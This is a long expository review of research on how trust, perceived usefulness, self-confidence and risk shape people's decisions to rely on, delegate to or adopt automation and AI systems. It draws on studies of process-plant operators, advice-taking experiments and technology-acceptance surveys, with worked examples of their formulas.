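# Trust in algorithmic systems and the decision to delegate thinking tasks to them

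## What trust, reliance, delegation and adoption mean

Algorithmic systems are computer programs that turn information into a judgement, a forecast, a text or an action. People have left mental work to them for decades. Pilots use autopilots and plant operators use automatic controllers, and more recently office workers, students and doctors have turned to chatbots. Psychologists, engineers and management researchers study what makes a person leave a task to such a system instead of doing it alone. A common answer is trust, which leads to the prediction that people and firms will take up AI only as fast as they come to trust it. Whether this prediction holds depends a good deal on what terms such as trust and adoption mean, and researchers have used them in several ways.

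Suppose an analyst at an insurance company owes her manager a report on last quarter's claims, and she has a chatbot that could write it. *Trust* is her attitude towards the chatbot, meaning how far she expects it to help her produce a sound report when she can't be sure it will and a wrong figure would harm her. *Reliance*, which some studies call dependence, is an action, such as copying a total from the chatbot's answer into her report, whatever she thinks of the chatbot. *Delegation* goes further, because the chatbot does the work in her place; for example, it writes the report and she sends it. *Adoption* is use that continues over months, as when she starts using the chatbot in spring and keeps using it. Her company or country can also adopt it.

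Trust, reliance, delegation and adoption can easily occur without one another. On the evening before a deadline, an employee may delegate her report to a chatbot she considers mediocre. A colleague may think the same chatbot excellent and still write his own reports, because he likes writing them or because his name goes on the cover. If both of them use it to tidy up emails, both have adopted it.

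### Trust as an attitude and trust as a willingness

Two definitions dominate the research. The older one comes from the study of people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable" to what another party does. The first party is willing because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. The first party takes on risk only by acting on this willingness. For example, a supervisor takes a risk by letting an employee handle an important account, because the supervisor will face the consequences if the employee mishandles it. In their model, a person takes such a risk when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. People can also cooperate without trust, for instance when a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, so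 that the person who cooperates has little to fear.

Engineers who study automation mostly use Lee and See's (2004) definition of trust, from *Trust in automation*, as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual could come to harm. The agent may be a person or a machine. To sort out rival definitions, Lee and See borrowed a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. For example, the analyst believes that the chatbot got last quarter's totals right (a belief), expects it to serve her well (an attitude), plans to let it write the report (an intention) and, if the network is working, does so (a behaviour). Lee and See class trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. The 1995 definition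 calls trust a "willingness", which they class as an intention.

They keep the steps apart because workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the machine on also affect whether an operator goes from one step to the next. Someone can trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to engage it. If trust is defined as the intention or the act, nobody can tell how much of the behaviour came from trust and how much from other factors, such as a lack of time.

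The 1995 text separates attitude from willingness less clearly than this suggests. Mayer and colleagues call the willingness "such an attitude", and in their model a person weighs trust against perceived risk before acting, which makes trust one input to the decision. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) tried to combine the two definitions in a single model. Suppose a driver says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour, but then stays on her usual road. Her words express an attitude, which they rename perceived trustworthiness. She weighs it against the risk she perceives, and the result is a willingness or unwillingness to follow the route. To fit the older paper into this model, Wisniewski and colleagues have to read "trust" as perceived trustworthiness at the step where the person weighs it against risk. That reading is sensible, and it also suggests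 that the original paper used "trust" in two senses.

Whether people delegate only to systems they trust depends partly on how trust is defined. If trust is a willingness to rely, the claim means little more than that people hand over tasks only when they are willing to. The claim may be false if trust is an attitude, since someone may delegate to a system they expect little from. They may also refuse to delegate to one they rate highly. From here on, *trust* means the attitude, and a willingness to rely counts as an intention. *Trustworthiness* means the properties of the system, and of the people who run it, that would justify the attitude.

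### Consulting or delegating, and trusting whom

The analyst can use the chatbot without handing over the whole report. She can ask it which trends look odd and then write the text herself. This is consultation, because the system's answer is one input and she decides. She can also let it write a draft that she checks and edits. This falls between consultation and delegation, and gets closer to delegation the less she checks.

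An experiment by Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, shows how much this matters. They introduced 121 people to three AI advisers, which differed in how well their recommendations and their reasons matched each participant's values. The participants then considered six tasks, among them making an apology, dividing a charity donation and screening job candidates. For each task they said which adviser, if any, they would consult, and which, if any, they would allow to act on their behalf. They chose no adviser in 12% of the choices about consulting and 38% of the choices about acting. The people, the advisers and the tasks were the same in both questions, so the difference comes from how much the participants would be giving up. They also chose no adviser in 27% of the choices about drafting a message for review, but those choices concerned a different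 set of situations, so that figure is harder to compare. All the choices were hypothetical, so the study recorded intentions rather than actual delegation.

Trust is directed at someone or something in particular. The analyst may think the chatbot accurate but suspect the company behind it of keeping her clients' data, or she may think well of the company but doubt that this model can add up a column of claims. Lee and See describe a range from trust in institutions to trust in a specific agent, and report that the two do not reliably go together. Employees' trust in a supervisor depends on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depends on whether they find it supportive and just. Lee and See still connect trust in a machine to its makers, since they include its purpose, meaning what its designers intended it for, among the grounds for trust,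 along with its performance and the way it works.

Mayer and his co-authors' definition of trust is hard to apply to the analyst's chatbot, because it covers only trust in another party that the truster perceives as acting with a will of its own. They wrote that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it. Some philosophers make a similar distinction about AI.

### How researchers measure each one

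Trust is an attitude and can't be observed directly, so researchers ask people about it. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) found thirty measures in use, of which sixteen were self-reports, nine recorded behaviour and the rest were physiological. The most cited self-report is a twelve-item checklist by Jian and colleagues from 2000, which includes questions on whether the system is deceptive or likely to cause harm. Researchers more commonly write their own scales for a particular study, often with a single question such as "to what degree do you trust this system?" These scales are quick, and a single question can work well, but they make it hard to apply one study's findings to another.

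Questionnaires can measure trust in different objects separately. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), a study in which an AI system helps an academic adviser plan a student's courses, asks participants to rate statements such as "I can trust the information presented by the advisor", with separate ratings for the human adviser, the AI assistant and the pair as a team. A nineteen-item scale by Körber, which *Measurement of Trust in Automation* also covers, includes a part on the developers' intentions. Researchers sometimes average all nineteen items into one trust score, which mixes opinions of the developers with opinions of the system.

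Behaviour is easier to observe than trust. The simplest measure is the *delegation rate*, the share of tasks that people leave to the system when they could have done them themselves. Researchers also count how often people accept a recommendation, take back control, or check the system's work before using it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* treats delegation as a strong sign of trust, because the person gives up control, but warns against inferring trust directly from any behaviour, because people may go along with a machine simply because they have too much to do. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people may also rely on a system to save time, to avoid risk, or out of curiosity about what it can do. For that reason, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge financial advice from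 AI, recommends measuring trust and reliance separately and recording, where possible, whether users accept, reject or verify the advice.

Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure reliance by degrees. The usual procedure, which *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) sets out, has a participant estimate some unknown quantity, then receive an estimate from another person, a group or an algorithm, and then give a final estimate. From the three numbers one calculates the *weight of advice*:

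weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the participant first says 40, the algorithm says 60, and the participant settles on 55. The participant has moved 15 of the 20 points towards the advice, so the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. The weight is 0 if the participant ignores the advice, 0.5 if they move halfway towards it, and 1 if they adopt it. It is negative if they move away from the advice and greater than 1 if they move past it. Logg, Minson and Moore used this measure in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) to compare advice from algorithms with advice from people.

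The formula divides by zero if the first answer equals the advice, and if the two are close, small changes produce extreme values. For example, a first answer of 59, advice of 60 and a final answer of 62 give a weight of 3. An average weight of 0.5 could come from a group in which everybody splits the difference, or from one in which half the members ignore the advice and half adopt it. Most important here, the participant always gives the final answer, so the measure captures reliance only within a consultation. Someone can give an algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.75 and still refuse to let it answer alone.

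Adoption figures come from surveys and usage records, which show how many people use a system and how often, but give little information about which tasks those people delegate to it. The insurance company's chatbot could have a thousand weekly users even if none of them let it write a whole report.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

None of these measures shows whether relying on the system was a good idea. In 1995 the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left the steering to a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for about a day before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See cite both cases and call these failures *misuse* and *disuse*. The usual terms now are *over-reliance*, following a system when it is wrong, and *under-reliance*, rejecting it when it is right and would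 have helped.

A made-up example shows why one needs both the over-reliance rate and the under-reliance rate. A system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user rejects 8 of the 80 right answers, an under-reliance rate of 10%, and accepts 14 of the 20 wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of 70%. In total, the user follows the system 86 times in 100, which on its own looks reasonable for a system that is right 80% of the time. A second user could also follow the system 86 times but accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

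| | Follows when the system is right (of 80) | Follows when it is wrong (of 20) | Follow rate | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 72 | 14 | 86% | 70% | 10% | 78 |
| Second user | 80 | 6 | 86% | 30% | 0% | 94 |

The questions are yes-or-no, so a user who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one, and the last column can be calculated from the others. Both users have the same follow rate, but the first gets 78 answers right, two fewer than the system would have alone, and the second gets 94.

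These definitions ignore what the user would have answered without the system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers disagree about which cases to count. Ten studies looked only at the final answer, as the table does, while another ten also used the answer participants gave before seeing the advice. The earlier answer matters because if the first user would have got 9 of those 14 questions wrong anyway, the system misled the user on only 5, and the other 9 are shared mistakes. The formulas that Raees and Papangelis list also divide by the number of cases in which user and system at first disagreed, rather than by the number of right or wrong answers the system gave. Percentages from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

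All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answer, but nobody does for the analyst's report, at least not in the same sense. Ibrahim and colleagues think the older measures fit language models poorly because a chatbot's text can be accurate in one paragraph and wrong in the next, or a matter of taste throughout. They define over-reliance more broadly, as either accepting wrong output or delegating where delegation is undesirable. Delegation can be undesirable even when the output is fine, but deciding when it is requires a judgement about what people ought to do for themselves.

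### Four views of what decides delegation

One view is that people delegate a task only when they trust the system, meaning that they expect it to serve them well despite the uncertainty. A rival view is that people delegate when a system improves the result or saves them effort, even if they have a low opinion of it. Other researchers argue that people keep tasks to stay in control, to remain accountable for the outcome, or because they enjoy the work. A fourth view, which is partly about what people ought to do, is that reliance should depend on evidence of how well a system performs the task, whether or not anyone trusts it.

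## The view that trust decides what people hand over

The case for trust begins with how little a user can know about a complex system. The analyst at the insurance company can't see how her chatbot arrives at a total, and if she recalculated every figure she might as well have written the report herself. She still has to decide whether to send it. Lee and See argue that people in this position fall back on trust. Trust replaces supervision when nobody can watch the work directly, and it lets people choose when they lack the time or knowledge to calculate the odds. Similarly, someone who hires an engineer can't check the engineer's calculations, but trusts the engineer because engineers go through a long education and answer to regulators.

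On this account, trust matters most when a system is too complex to understand fully and no written procedure covers the situation. It should matter less in stable work with fixed procedures. Lee and See add that trust guides reliance without completely determining it, a more modest claim than policymakers have made.

### Trust as the mental side of delegation

Two cognitive scientists in Rome worked out in detail what this trust consists of. "Trust is the mental counter-part of delegation", wrote Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*. A person who delegates gives another agent an action that belongs to her own plan, and trust is the state of mind in which she does so. Their list of the beliefs involved starts with these three, applied here to the analyst:

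- Competence: she believes that the chatbot can produce the report she needs.
- Disposition: she believes that it will actually do so when she asks.
- Dependence: she believes that she needs the chatbot for this report, or at least that she is better off using it than not. (Here the word does not mean reliance.)

She also believes that the report will get done thanks to the chatbot. If the other agent has a mind, she must also believe that it intends to do the task, won't change its mind, and is confident of its own ability. The 2000 paper deals only with agents that have minds, but Castelfranchi and Falcone apply the idea more widely. In *Principles of Trust for MAS. Cognitive Anatomy, Social Importance, and Quantification* (1998), they had already treated reliance on objects and tools as the most basic form of non-social trust.

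They were arguing against the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that in commerce the word "trust" adds nothing to a calculation of risk. They agreed that Williamson would be right if trust were only an estimated probability of success. But people base that estimate on beliefs, and different beliefs can lead to different decisions even when the estimate is the same. Suppose the analyst puts the chance of a sound report at 70%. If she thinks the chatbot is poor at arithmetic, she might look for a better one. If she thinks the chatbot is excellent but the claims data are incomplete, she would repair the data. She might also be willing to delegate in only one of these cases.

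Castelfranchi and Falcone still give trust a number, which they calculate from the beliefs:

degree of trust = certainty about opportunity × certainty about ability × certainty that the other will act

Opportunity covers outside conditions, such as whether the data are complete. If the analyst's three certainties are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, her degree of trust is about 0.65. If her certainty about the chatbot's ability drops to 0.3, her degree of trust falls to about 0.24, because the certainties are multiplied and one low value makes the result low. The formula assumes that the beliefs are independent, which is doubtful, since someone who thinks a system is able will often also expect it to perform.

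A person who trusts a system highly may still not delegate a task to it, because they must also accept the remaining risk, and people differ in how much risk they accept. Some refuse any possible loss above a certain size, however unlikely it is and however much they could gain. The analyst may let the chatbot write an internal memo but not a filing to the regulator, although she trusts it equally for both. She needs less trust when the situation is safer, for example when a colleague would catch a wrong total.

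The belief about dependence makes it hard to compare trust with other explanations. The employee who left her report to a mediocre chatbot before a deadline believed that she was better off using it, which is very close to what other researchers call usefulness. If this belief counts as part of trust, usefulness is no longer a separate explanation. To find out whether trust decides delegation, researchers have to measure what people think of the system's competence and disposition separately from what they stand to gain by using it.

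### Muir and the study of operators

Experiments on trust in machines go back to Muir, who wrote her doctoral thesis in Neville Moray's research group in Toronto in the 1980s. She started from research on people, in which the sociologist Bernard Barber had described trust as three expectations: that the natural and social order will persist, that others will do their jobs competently, and that they will put their duty to others before their own interests. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), a US Air Force report, reviews how Muir applied these expectations to machines. The first becomes the constancy of physical laws, which lets an operator predict what a plant will do next. Competence means the machine does its job properly. Duty becomes relevant when the machine has information or authority that the operator lacks.

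Muir also expected trust in machines to develop as the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna say it does in close relationships, where people first find a partner predictable, then dependable, and finally have faith in them. When Muir and Moray tested this in a simulated pasteurisation plant, they found the opposite order, with faith first and predictability last. Lee and See explain that the operators had read what the automation was for before they saw it run, so at first they could only take it on faith. But when Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the experiment with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), faith was not the best predictor of overall trust, so the order in which trust develops is uncertain.

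Muir found that competence, the expectation that a machine does its job, came closest to what operators meant when they said they trusted it, according to *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. Operators' distrust could also be quite specific. When a pump had a faulty display, they trusted its control system less, even though the control system worked well. Their distrust did not spread to similar pumps that ran independently.

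### How trust changes, and when operators switch

Lee and Moray continued this work with a similar plant. Pasteurisation heats a liquid such as milk to kill germs, and in the simulation operators could run the equipment by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. During some trials the experimenters introduced a fault, so that the plant delivered a value higher or lower than the operator had set. Operators rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 10. Lee and Moray then fitted an equation to the ratings, which Raeth and Reising reproduce. With its coefficients multiplied out, it reads:

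trust now = 0.570 × trust before − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × fault before + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × performance before

"Before" means on the previous trial. Performance is a percentage of the best possible result, and the fault is a code from 1 for the smallest to 4 for the largest. The earlier fault has already lowered the previous trust rating, so the plus sign in front of it means that the damage fades faster than it otherwise would, not that old faults raise trust.

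To see how the equation behaves, suppose a fault of the largest size appears and either lasts for a single trial or persists. Suppose also that performance stays at 80% throughout, which is a simplification because faults usually reduce performance.

| Trial | Trust if the fault lasts one trial | Trust if the fault stays |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Fault appears | 6.2 | 6.2 |
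| One trial later | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Two trials later | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Three trials later | 8.9 | 5.2 |

After a brief fault, trust recovers most of the way at once and the rest slowly. Under a lasting fault, it falls towards 5. Lee and Moray tried adding older trials to the equation, but this did not improve its fit to the data. Earlier events still have some influence because the previous trust rating carries their effects forward.

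The equation describes how trust changes but not when operators hand over control. To explain that, Lee and Moray added self-confidence, meaning operators' belief about how well they could run the plant by hand. In the second of four experiments with the plant reported in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), operators' choices followed their trust in the controllers combined with their self-confidence. The resulting rule, which Lee and Moray published in 1994, is that operators tend to switch to the automatic controller when their trust exceeds their self-confidence, and to manual control when the reverse is true. For example, an operator who rates her trust at 6 and her self-confidence at 4 would leave the pump to the controller. A colleague who rates his trust at 8 and his self-confidence at 9 would run it by hand, although he trusts the controller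 more than she does.

A statistical model with trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. The third experiment gave similar results with different faults. These figures are large for research on behaviour, but they can't be attributed to trust alone. Some operators leaned towards or away from automation, in line with their general attitudes to it. Models of this type also predict present use partly from past use, so habit contributes too.

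Studies outside the plant support the idea that self-confidence matters. Lee and See describe an experiment in which drivers used a navigation aid that made errors. The errors reduced trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where the drivers were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic aid that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

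One result from the plant fits the rule less easily. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), some disturbances made the plant hard to control by hand. Under the rule, operators failing at manual control should lose self-confidence and switch to automatic, but very few switched. Most carried on by hand, even when this ended in a catastrophic failure. When faults made automatic control impossible, operators did switch to manual. The rule still holds if those who kept failing remained confident, or if they trusted the automatic controller even less than themselves. Otherwise, something besides the comparison of trust and self-confidence kept them using manual control.

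Engineers soon wanted to use these findings in design. Raeth and Reising adapted the trust equation to predict how much work a fighter pilot would leave to automatic aids during a mission. They added a term for danger and a longer memory of past faults. They admitted that no experimental data supported their new scale of fault sizes. Their published work was a simulation, so it applies the view that trust governs delegation but doesn't test it.

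### What trust in a machine rests on

Lee and See name performance, process and purpose as the three grounds for trusting a system. Performance includes how reliably the system has worked so far, process includes whether its methods suit the task, and purpose includes whether the operator is using it as its designers intended. These correspond roughly to the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in each other. A plant operator may trust a controller because it has held the right temperature all week, because she understands how it adjusts the heating, or because she has read in the manual that it was designed for this product. Lee and See expect trust to be stable when it has several grounds and fragile when it has only one. An operator who relies only on the week's record may stop trusting the controller after one bad morning.

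Trust and reliance also reinforce each other. An operator who distrusts an automatic controller leaves it off and never sees it run well, so her opinion has little chance to improve. An operator who trusts it slightly more switches it on, watches it succeed and trusts it more still. Lee and See think this is why two people who start with nearly the same attitude can end up at opposite extremes, one using automatic control all the time and the other never. A correlation between trust and reliance is therefore hard to interpret, because relying on a system may have produced the trust.

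There is some evidence that trust matters more with machines than with people. In an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, described by Lee and See, participants ran a pasteurisation plant and could delegate control of a pump. Some knew that an automatic controller would take over. Others thought another person would, though it was in fact the same controller. Trust was more closely related to delegation among those who knew they were dealing with a machine. One possible reason is that operators feel solely responsible for the result when they delegate to a machine, but can share the responsibility when they delegate to a colleague.

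Hoff and Bashir later reviewed 101 papers, published between January 2002 and June 2013, and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. *Dispositional trust* is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. *Situational trust* depends on the circumstances, such as how busy the person is or how risky the task seems. *Learned trust* comes from what the person knows about the system from its reputation or from using it. The analyst might be wary of software in general, more willing to trust it on a quiet day, and quite confident in this chatbot after three months. If someone asks her about trust, her answer will mix all three. Hoff and Bashir also identified conditions that strengthen or weaken the relationship between trust and reliance, so on their account, too, the relationship varies.

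Air traffic controllers provide a reason to doubt that trust is always the right concept. The review *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* mentions some evidence that controllers think about whether their equipment works rather than whether they trust it. Since the mid-1990s, several European control centres have used an alarm that warns of aircraft on conflicting courses, and the word "trust" never appears in the British reports on it that the review examined. Controllers knew the alarm was sometimes unreliable but came to accept it and rely on it. The review concludes that controllers will trust automation if they understand its limits and can clearly see its benefits. One could just as well conclude that they used the alarm because of its benefits, and that trust had little influence on their decision.

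### Later tests

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran three experiments to test whether people decide to use optional automation by comparing their trust in it with their confidence in themselves. Earlier studies of optional automation had suggested that its accuracy and the difficulty of the task did not affect this decision. Patton found this surprising because both affect how much people rely on automation that is always present.

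In the first experiment, participants managed a warehouse while doing a second task, with either a lower or a higher workload. Those with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more, as the rule predicts. The higher workload did not increase use, but it did not change self-confidence either, so this is also consistent with the rule. In the second experiment, participants had to detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. Their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. Trust and self-confidence were again related to use, but Patton measured them only at the end, so it is unknown whether they changed as the task became harder.

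The third experiment used the same ship-detection task and examined how difficult it felt to participants. They used the automation more when the work felt heavy, as one would expect if they wanted to save effort. Changes in the difference between their trust and self-confidence also influenced how much they used it, so Patton's results support Lee and Moray's rule as part of the explanation. However, Patton's review of earlier studies concluded that trust and dependence do not correlate strongly.

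Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask Not What AI Can Do, but What AI Should Do*, compared trust with other explanations for delegation. They collected 100 tasks from academic papers, the media and everyday life, and asked people how much of each task they would give to AI, from none to all. Respondents also rated their motivation to do each task, its difficulty, its risk, and their trust in AI to do it. Of these factors, trust correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate. Few respondents wanted AI to take over completely, and most preferred that a person lead and AI assist.

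This survey is probably the most direct support for the view from research on AI, but it came before ChatGPT, and most respondents had to imagine systems they had never used. They reported preferences and did not delegate anything. The questions about trust also covered whether a machine could do the task well. Some of the correlation may therefore mean only that people would give AI the tasks they think it is good at, and someone who believes that usefulness decides what people hand over would also expect that.

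### From operators to whole societies

Policymakers apply the same idea to adoption by whole populations. In its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, appointed by the European Commission, called trustworthiness "a prerequisite for people and societies to develop, deploy and use AI systems" and warned that uptake might suffer without it. If this is right, rules that make AI safer also help companies sell it.

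The group wrote about trustworthiness, but whether people use a system depends on what they believe about it. The argument therefore needs several steps: developers make systems that deserve trust, people notice this and come to trust them, and then people use them. People may fail to notice that a system is trustworthy, or they may trust one that isn't. They may also use a system without trusting it.

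Lee and See cite an older study in which differences in social trust between countries accounted for more than 64% of the variance in internet adoption. This seems to support the policy claim, but social trust is trust in other people, and countries where it is high also tend to be rich, so people there could more easily afford computers.

### What the view predicts

The view has a strict version and a looser one. In the strict version, which the policy claim comes close to, people don't delegate to a system unless they trust it. Many people who distrust a system and delegate to it anyway would be enough to refute this. In the looser version, which Lee and See hold, more trust makes delegation more likely, while workload, risk and self-confidence also play a part. The looser version is harder to refute, but it still leads to predictions that experiments and surveys can test:

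- People who trust a system more should delegate more to it, even when researchers compare people who find it equally useful and would save the same effort.
- If researchers raise or lower trust without changing the system, for example by describing it differently, delegation should change in the same direction.
- A person's trust should predict delegation better once researchers subtract the person's self-confidence.
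- Trust should matter more when users can't easily check a system's work, and people should demand more of it when mistakes would be costly.
- People whose trust exceeds what a system deserves should follow it more often when it is wrong.
- In a population, adoption should grow mainly among those who trust the technology, and it should slow down or stop if trust falls.

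## The view that usefulness and saved effort decide

In the 1980s, companies were spending heavily on office computers and needed employees to use them. Researchers in information systems, the field that studies computing in organisations, tried to predict which employees would. They looked mainly at what people expected to gain, and their best-known models did not include trust. On this view, the employee with a deadline gives her report to a mediocre chatbot because she expects it to get the report done with less work.

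### The technology acceptance model and UTAUT

In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) traced the use of a system to two beliefs. *Perceived usefulness* is how far a person believes the system would improve their performance at work. *Perceived ease of use* is how far they believe using it would be free of effort. People rate statements about each belief, such as "Using the system would improve my job performance" for usefulness and "Learning to operate the system would be easy for me" for ease of use.

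In the resulting *technology acceptance model*, both beliefs shape a person's intention to use the system, and the intention leads to use. Ease of use also raises usefulness, because a program that takes less effort to operate leaves more time for the work itself. Ease of use covers only the effort of operating the system. If the analyst expects the chatbot to save her an afternoon of writing, that counts as usefulness, which Davis's questionnaire measures partly with a statement about finishing tasks more quickly.

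Davis found that ease of use correlated at 0.45 with current use in one study and at 0.59 with future use in another (1 is a perfect correlation). Usefulness correlated more strongly in both. Further analysis suggested that ease of use matters mostly because it makes a system more useful. If so, people may still use an awkward program that does an important job, but they won't use a program that does nothing they need just because it is easy.

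By 2003 this model had at least seven rivals. Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, compared all eight by following employees at four organisations for six months after they were trained on a new system. The models explained between 17% and 53% of the variance in intention, meaning the differences between people in how firmly they planned to use the system. Venkatesh and colleagues then merged them into the *unified theory of acceptance and use of technology*, or UTAUT, which has four main factors:

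- Performance expectancy: how far people believe the system will help them do their job better. It absorbs perceived usefulness.
- Effort expectancy: how easy they think the system is to use.
- Social influence: whether people who matter to them think they should use it.
- Facilitating conditions: whether they have the equipment and support they need, such as a help desk.

The first three factors shape intention, while facilitating conditions affect use directly. The strength of these effects varies with a person's age, gender and experience, and with whether use is voluntary. UTAUT explained 69% of the variance in intention in the original data and 70% at two other organisations. In all three surveys that Venkatesh and colleagues used to compare the older models, the factor corresponding to performance expectancy was the strongest predictor in every model that had one. Effort expectancy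 mattered only immediately after training.

These percentages overstate how much usefulness explains. In the data from the first four organisations, performance expectancy correlated with intention at 0.38 to 0.44. Squaring those correlations shows that it accounts for only 14% to 19% of the variance by itself. Much of the rest of the explained variance comes from other factors and from letting their effects vary between groups. The technology acceptance model, for example, explained about 35% of the variance in its simple form and 52% once the effects could differ between men and women.

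Venkatesh and colleagues also asked employees whether they liked using the system. Liking it predicted intention to use it only in models that left out usefulness and ease of use, so the researchers called the connection spurious and dropped it. Someone who thinks usefulness decides delegation could argue that people also come to trust whatever helps them, and that trust would predict nothing further once researchers accounted for usefulness. To test this, researchers have to measure both in the same people.

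### Adding trust to the model

Online shopping was an early test because customers had to use a website and also pay a company they could not see. In *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003) surveyed 213 business students about the online shop where they had last bought a book or CD. The students rated how useful and easy to use the website was. They also rated the vendor's integrity, goodwill, ability and predictability, which together made up trust. Gefen and colleagues left out trust in the technology itself because they thought a technology lacks integrity and goodwill. For the analyst, the equivalent of trust in the vendor would be trust in the company that makes the chatbot.

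In their model, trust affects intention in two ways. It may directly make customers more willing to deal with a vendor, whatever they think of its website. It may also act indirectly by making the website seem more useful, since a good search page is of little use if the books never arrive. The direct path coefficients were 0.40 for usefulness and 0.26 for trust, and the model explained 61% of the variance in intention.

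These coefficients are *standardised*, meaning they measure differences in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. In this sample it was 1.21 points for trust, 1.31 for usefulness and 1.46 for intention, all on seven-point scales. If two students find their websites equally useful and equally easy to use, but their trust in the vendor differs by 1.21 points, their predicted intentions differ by 0.26 × 1.46, or about 0.4 points. If they instead differ by 1.31 points on usefulness, with equal trust and ease of use, their predicted intentions differ by about 0.6 points.

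By itself, trust correlated with intention at 0.62, much more than 0.26. The published correlations show where the difference comes from:

correlation of trust with intention = 0.26 (direct) + 0.23 (overlap with usefulness) + 0.13 (overlap with ease of use) = 0.62

The overlap with usefulness is the coefficient for usefulness (0.40) times the correlation between trust and usefulness (0.57). It may exist because trust makes a shop seem useful, as the model assumes, but it would look the same if useful shops earned trust or if a well-made website improved both ratings. Gefen and colleagues acknowledge that only theory, not their data, supports interpreting the model's paths as causal.

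A coefficient of 0.40 does not mean that usefulness decides 40% of purchases. Coefficients also depend on who takes part, and everyone in this sample had already bought from the shop, so people who distrusted it too much to try it were missing. *Inexperience and experience with online stores*, a companion study by Gefen, Karahanna and Straub, compared repeat customers with potential ones. Both trust and usefulness influenced the intentions of repeat customers, but only trust influenced those of potential customers. Usefulness may therefore influence people mainly after they have started using a service.

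The outcome that the 213 students rated is also a problem. "Intention" meant being willing to give the vendor their credit card number and other information. Gefen and colleagues note that Mayer and his co-authors would call this willingness trust. We would expect trust to predict something so similar to itself, so the fact that usefulness still predicted it better supports the usefulness view. The students' average trust rating also fits poorly with the strict claim that people only use what they trust. It was 3.15 on a scale where 4 is neutral, although all of them had bought from the vendor they were rating. However, books and CDs are cheap, and people may demand more trust before a larger purchase.

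Pavlou (2003), in *Consumer Acceptance of Electronic Commerce*, added perceived risk, a customer's belief that they might suffer a loss. He tested the model on 103 students, who spent ten minutes exploring online shops, and on 155 consumers who answered an emailed invitation. The direct coefficients for usefulness and trust were 0.25 and 0.18 among the students, and 0.33 and 0.35 among the consumers. Trust also had indirect effects through the other beliefs, which can be calculated by multiplying the coefficients along each route.

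| Route from trust to intention | Students | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Through usefulness | 0.31 × 0.25 = 0.08 | 0.41 × 0.33 = 0.14 |
| Through ease of use | 0.34 × 0.02 = 0.01 | 0.64 × 0.12 = 0.08 |
| Through ease of use, then usefulness | 0.34 × 0.39 × 0.25 = 0.03 | 0.64 × 0.49 × 0.33 = 0.10 |
| Through lower perceived risk | −0.33 × −0.31 = 0.10 | −0.63 × −0.11 = 0.07 |

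The indirect effects of trust add up to 0.22 for the students and 0.39 for the consumers, slightly more than the direct effect in each group. If Pavlou's model has the causal directions right, the direct coefficients alone leave out more than half of trust's influence. If usefulness affects trust instead, part of that influence should be attributed to usefulness.

### Usefulness and trust in surveys about AI

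Many researchers now apply these models to AI. The literature search for *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (2026), a review limited to one year and one statistical method, returned 151 records. The most relevant synthesis, *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026), combined 40 studies. It found that perceived usefulness and performance expectancy affected people's intention to use AI indirectly, through trust and attitudes.

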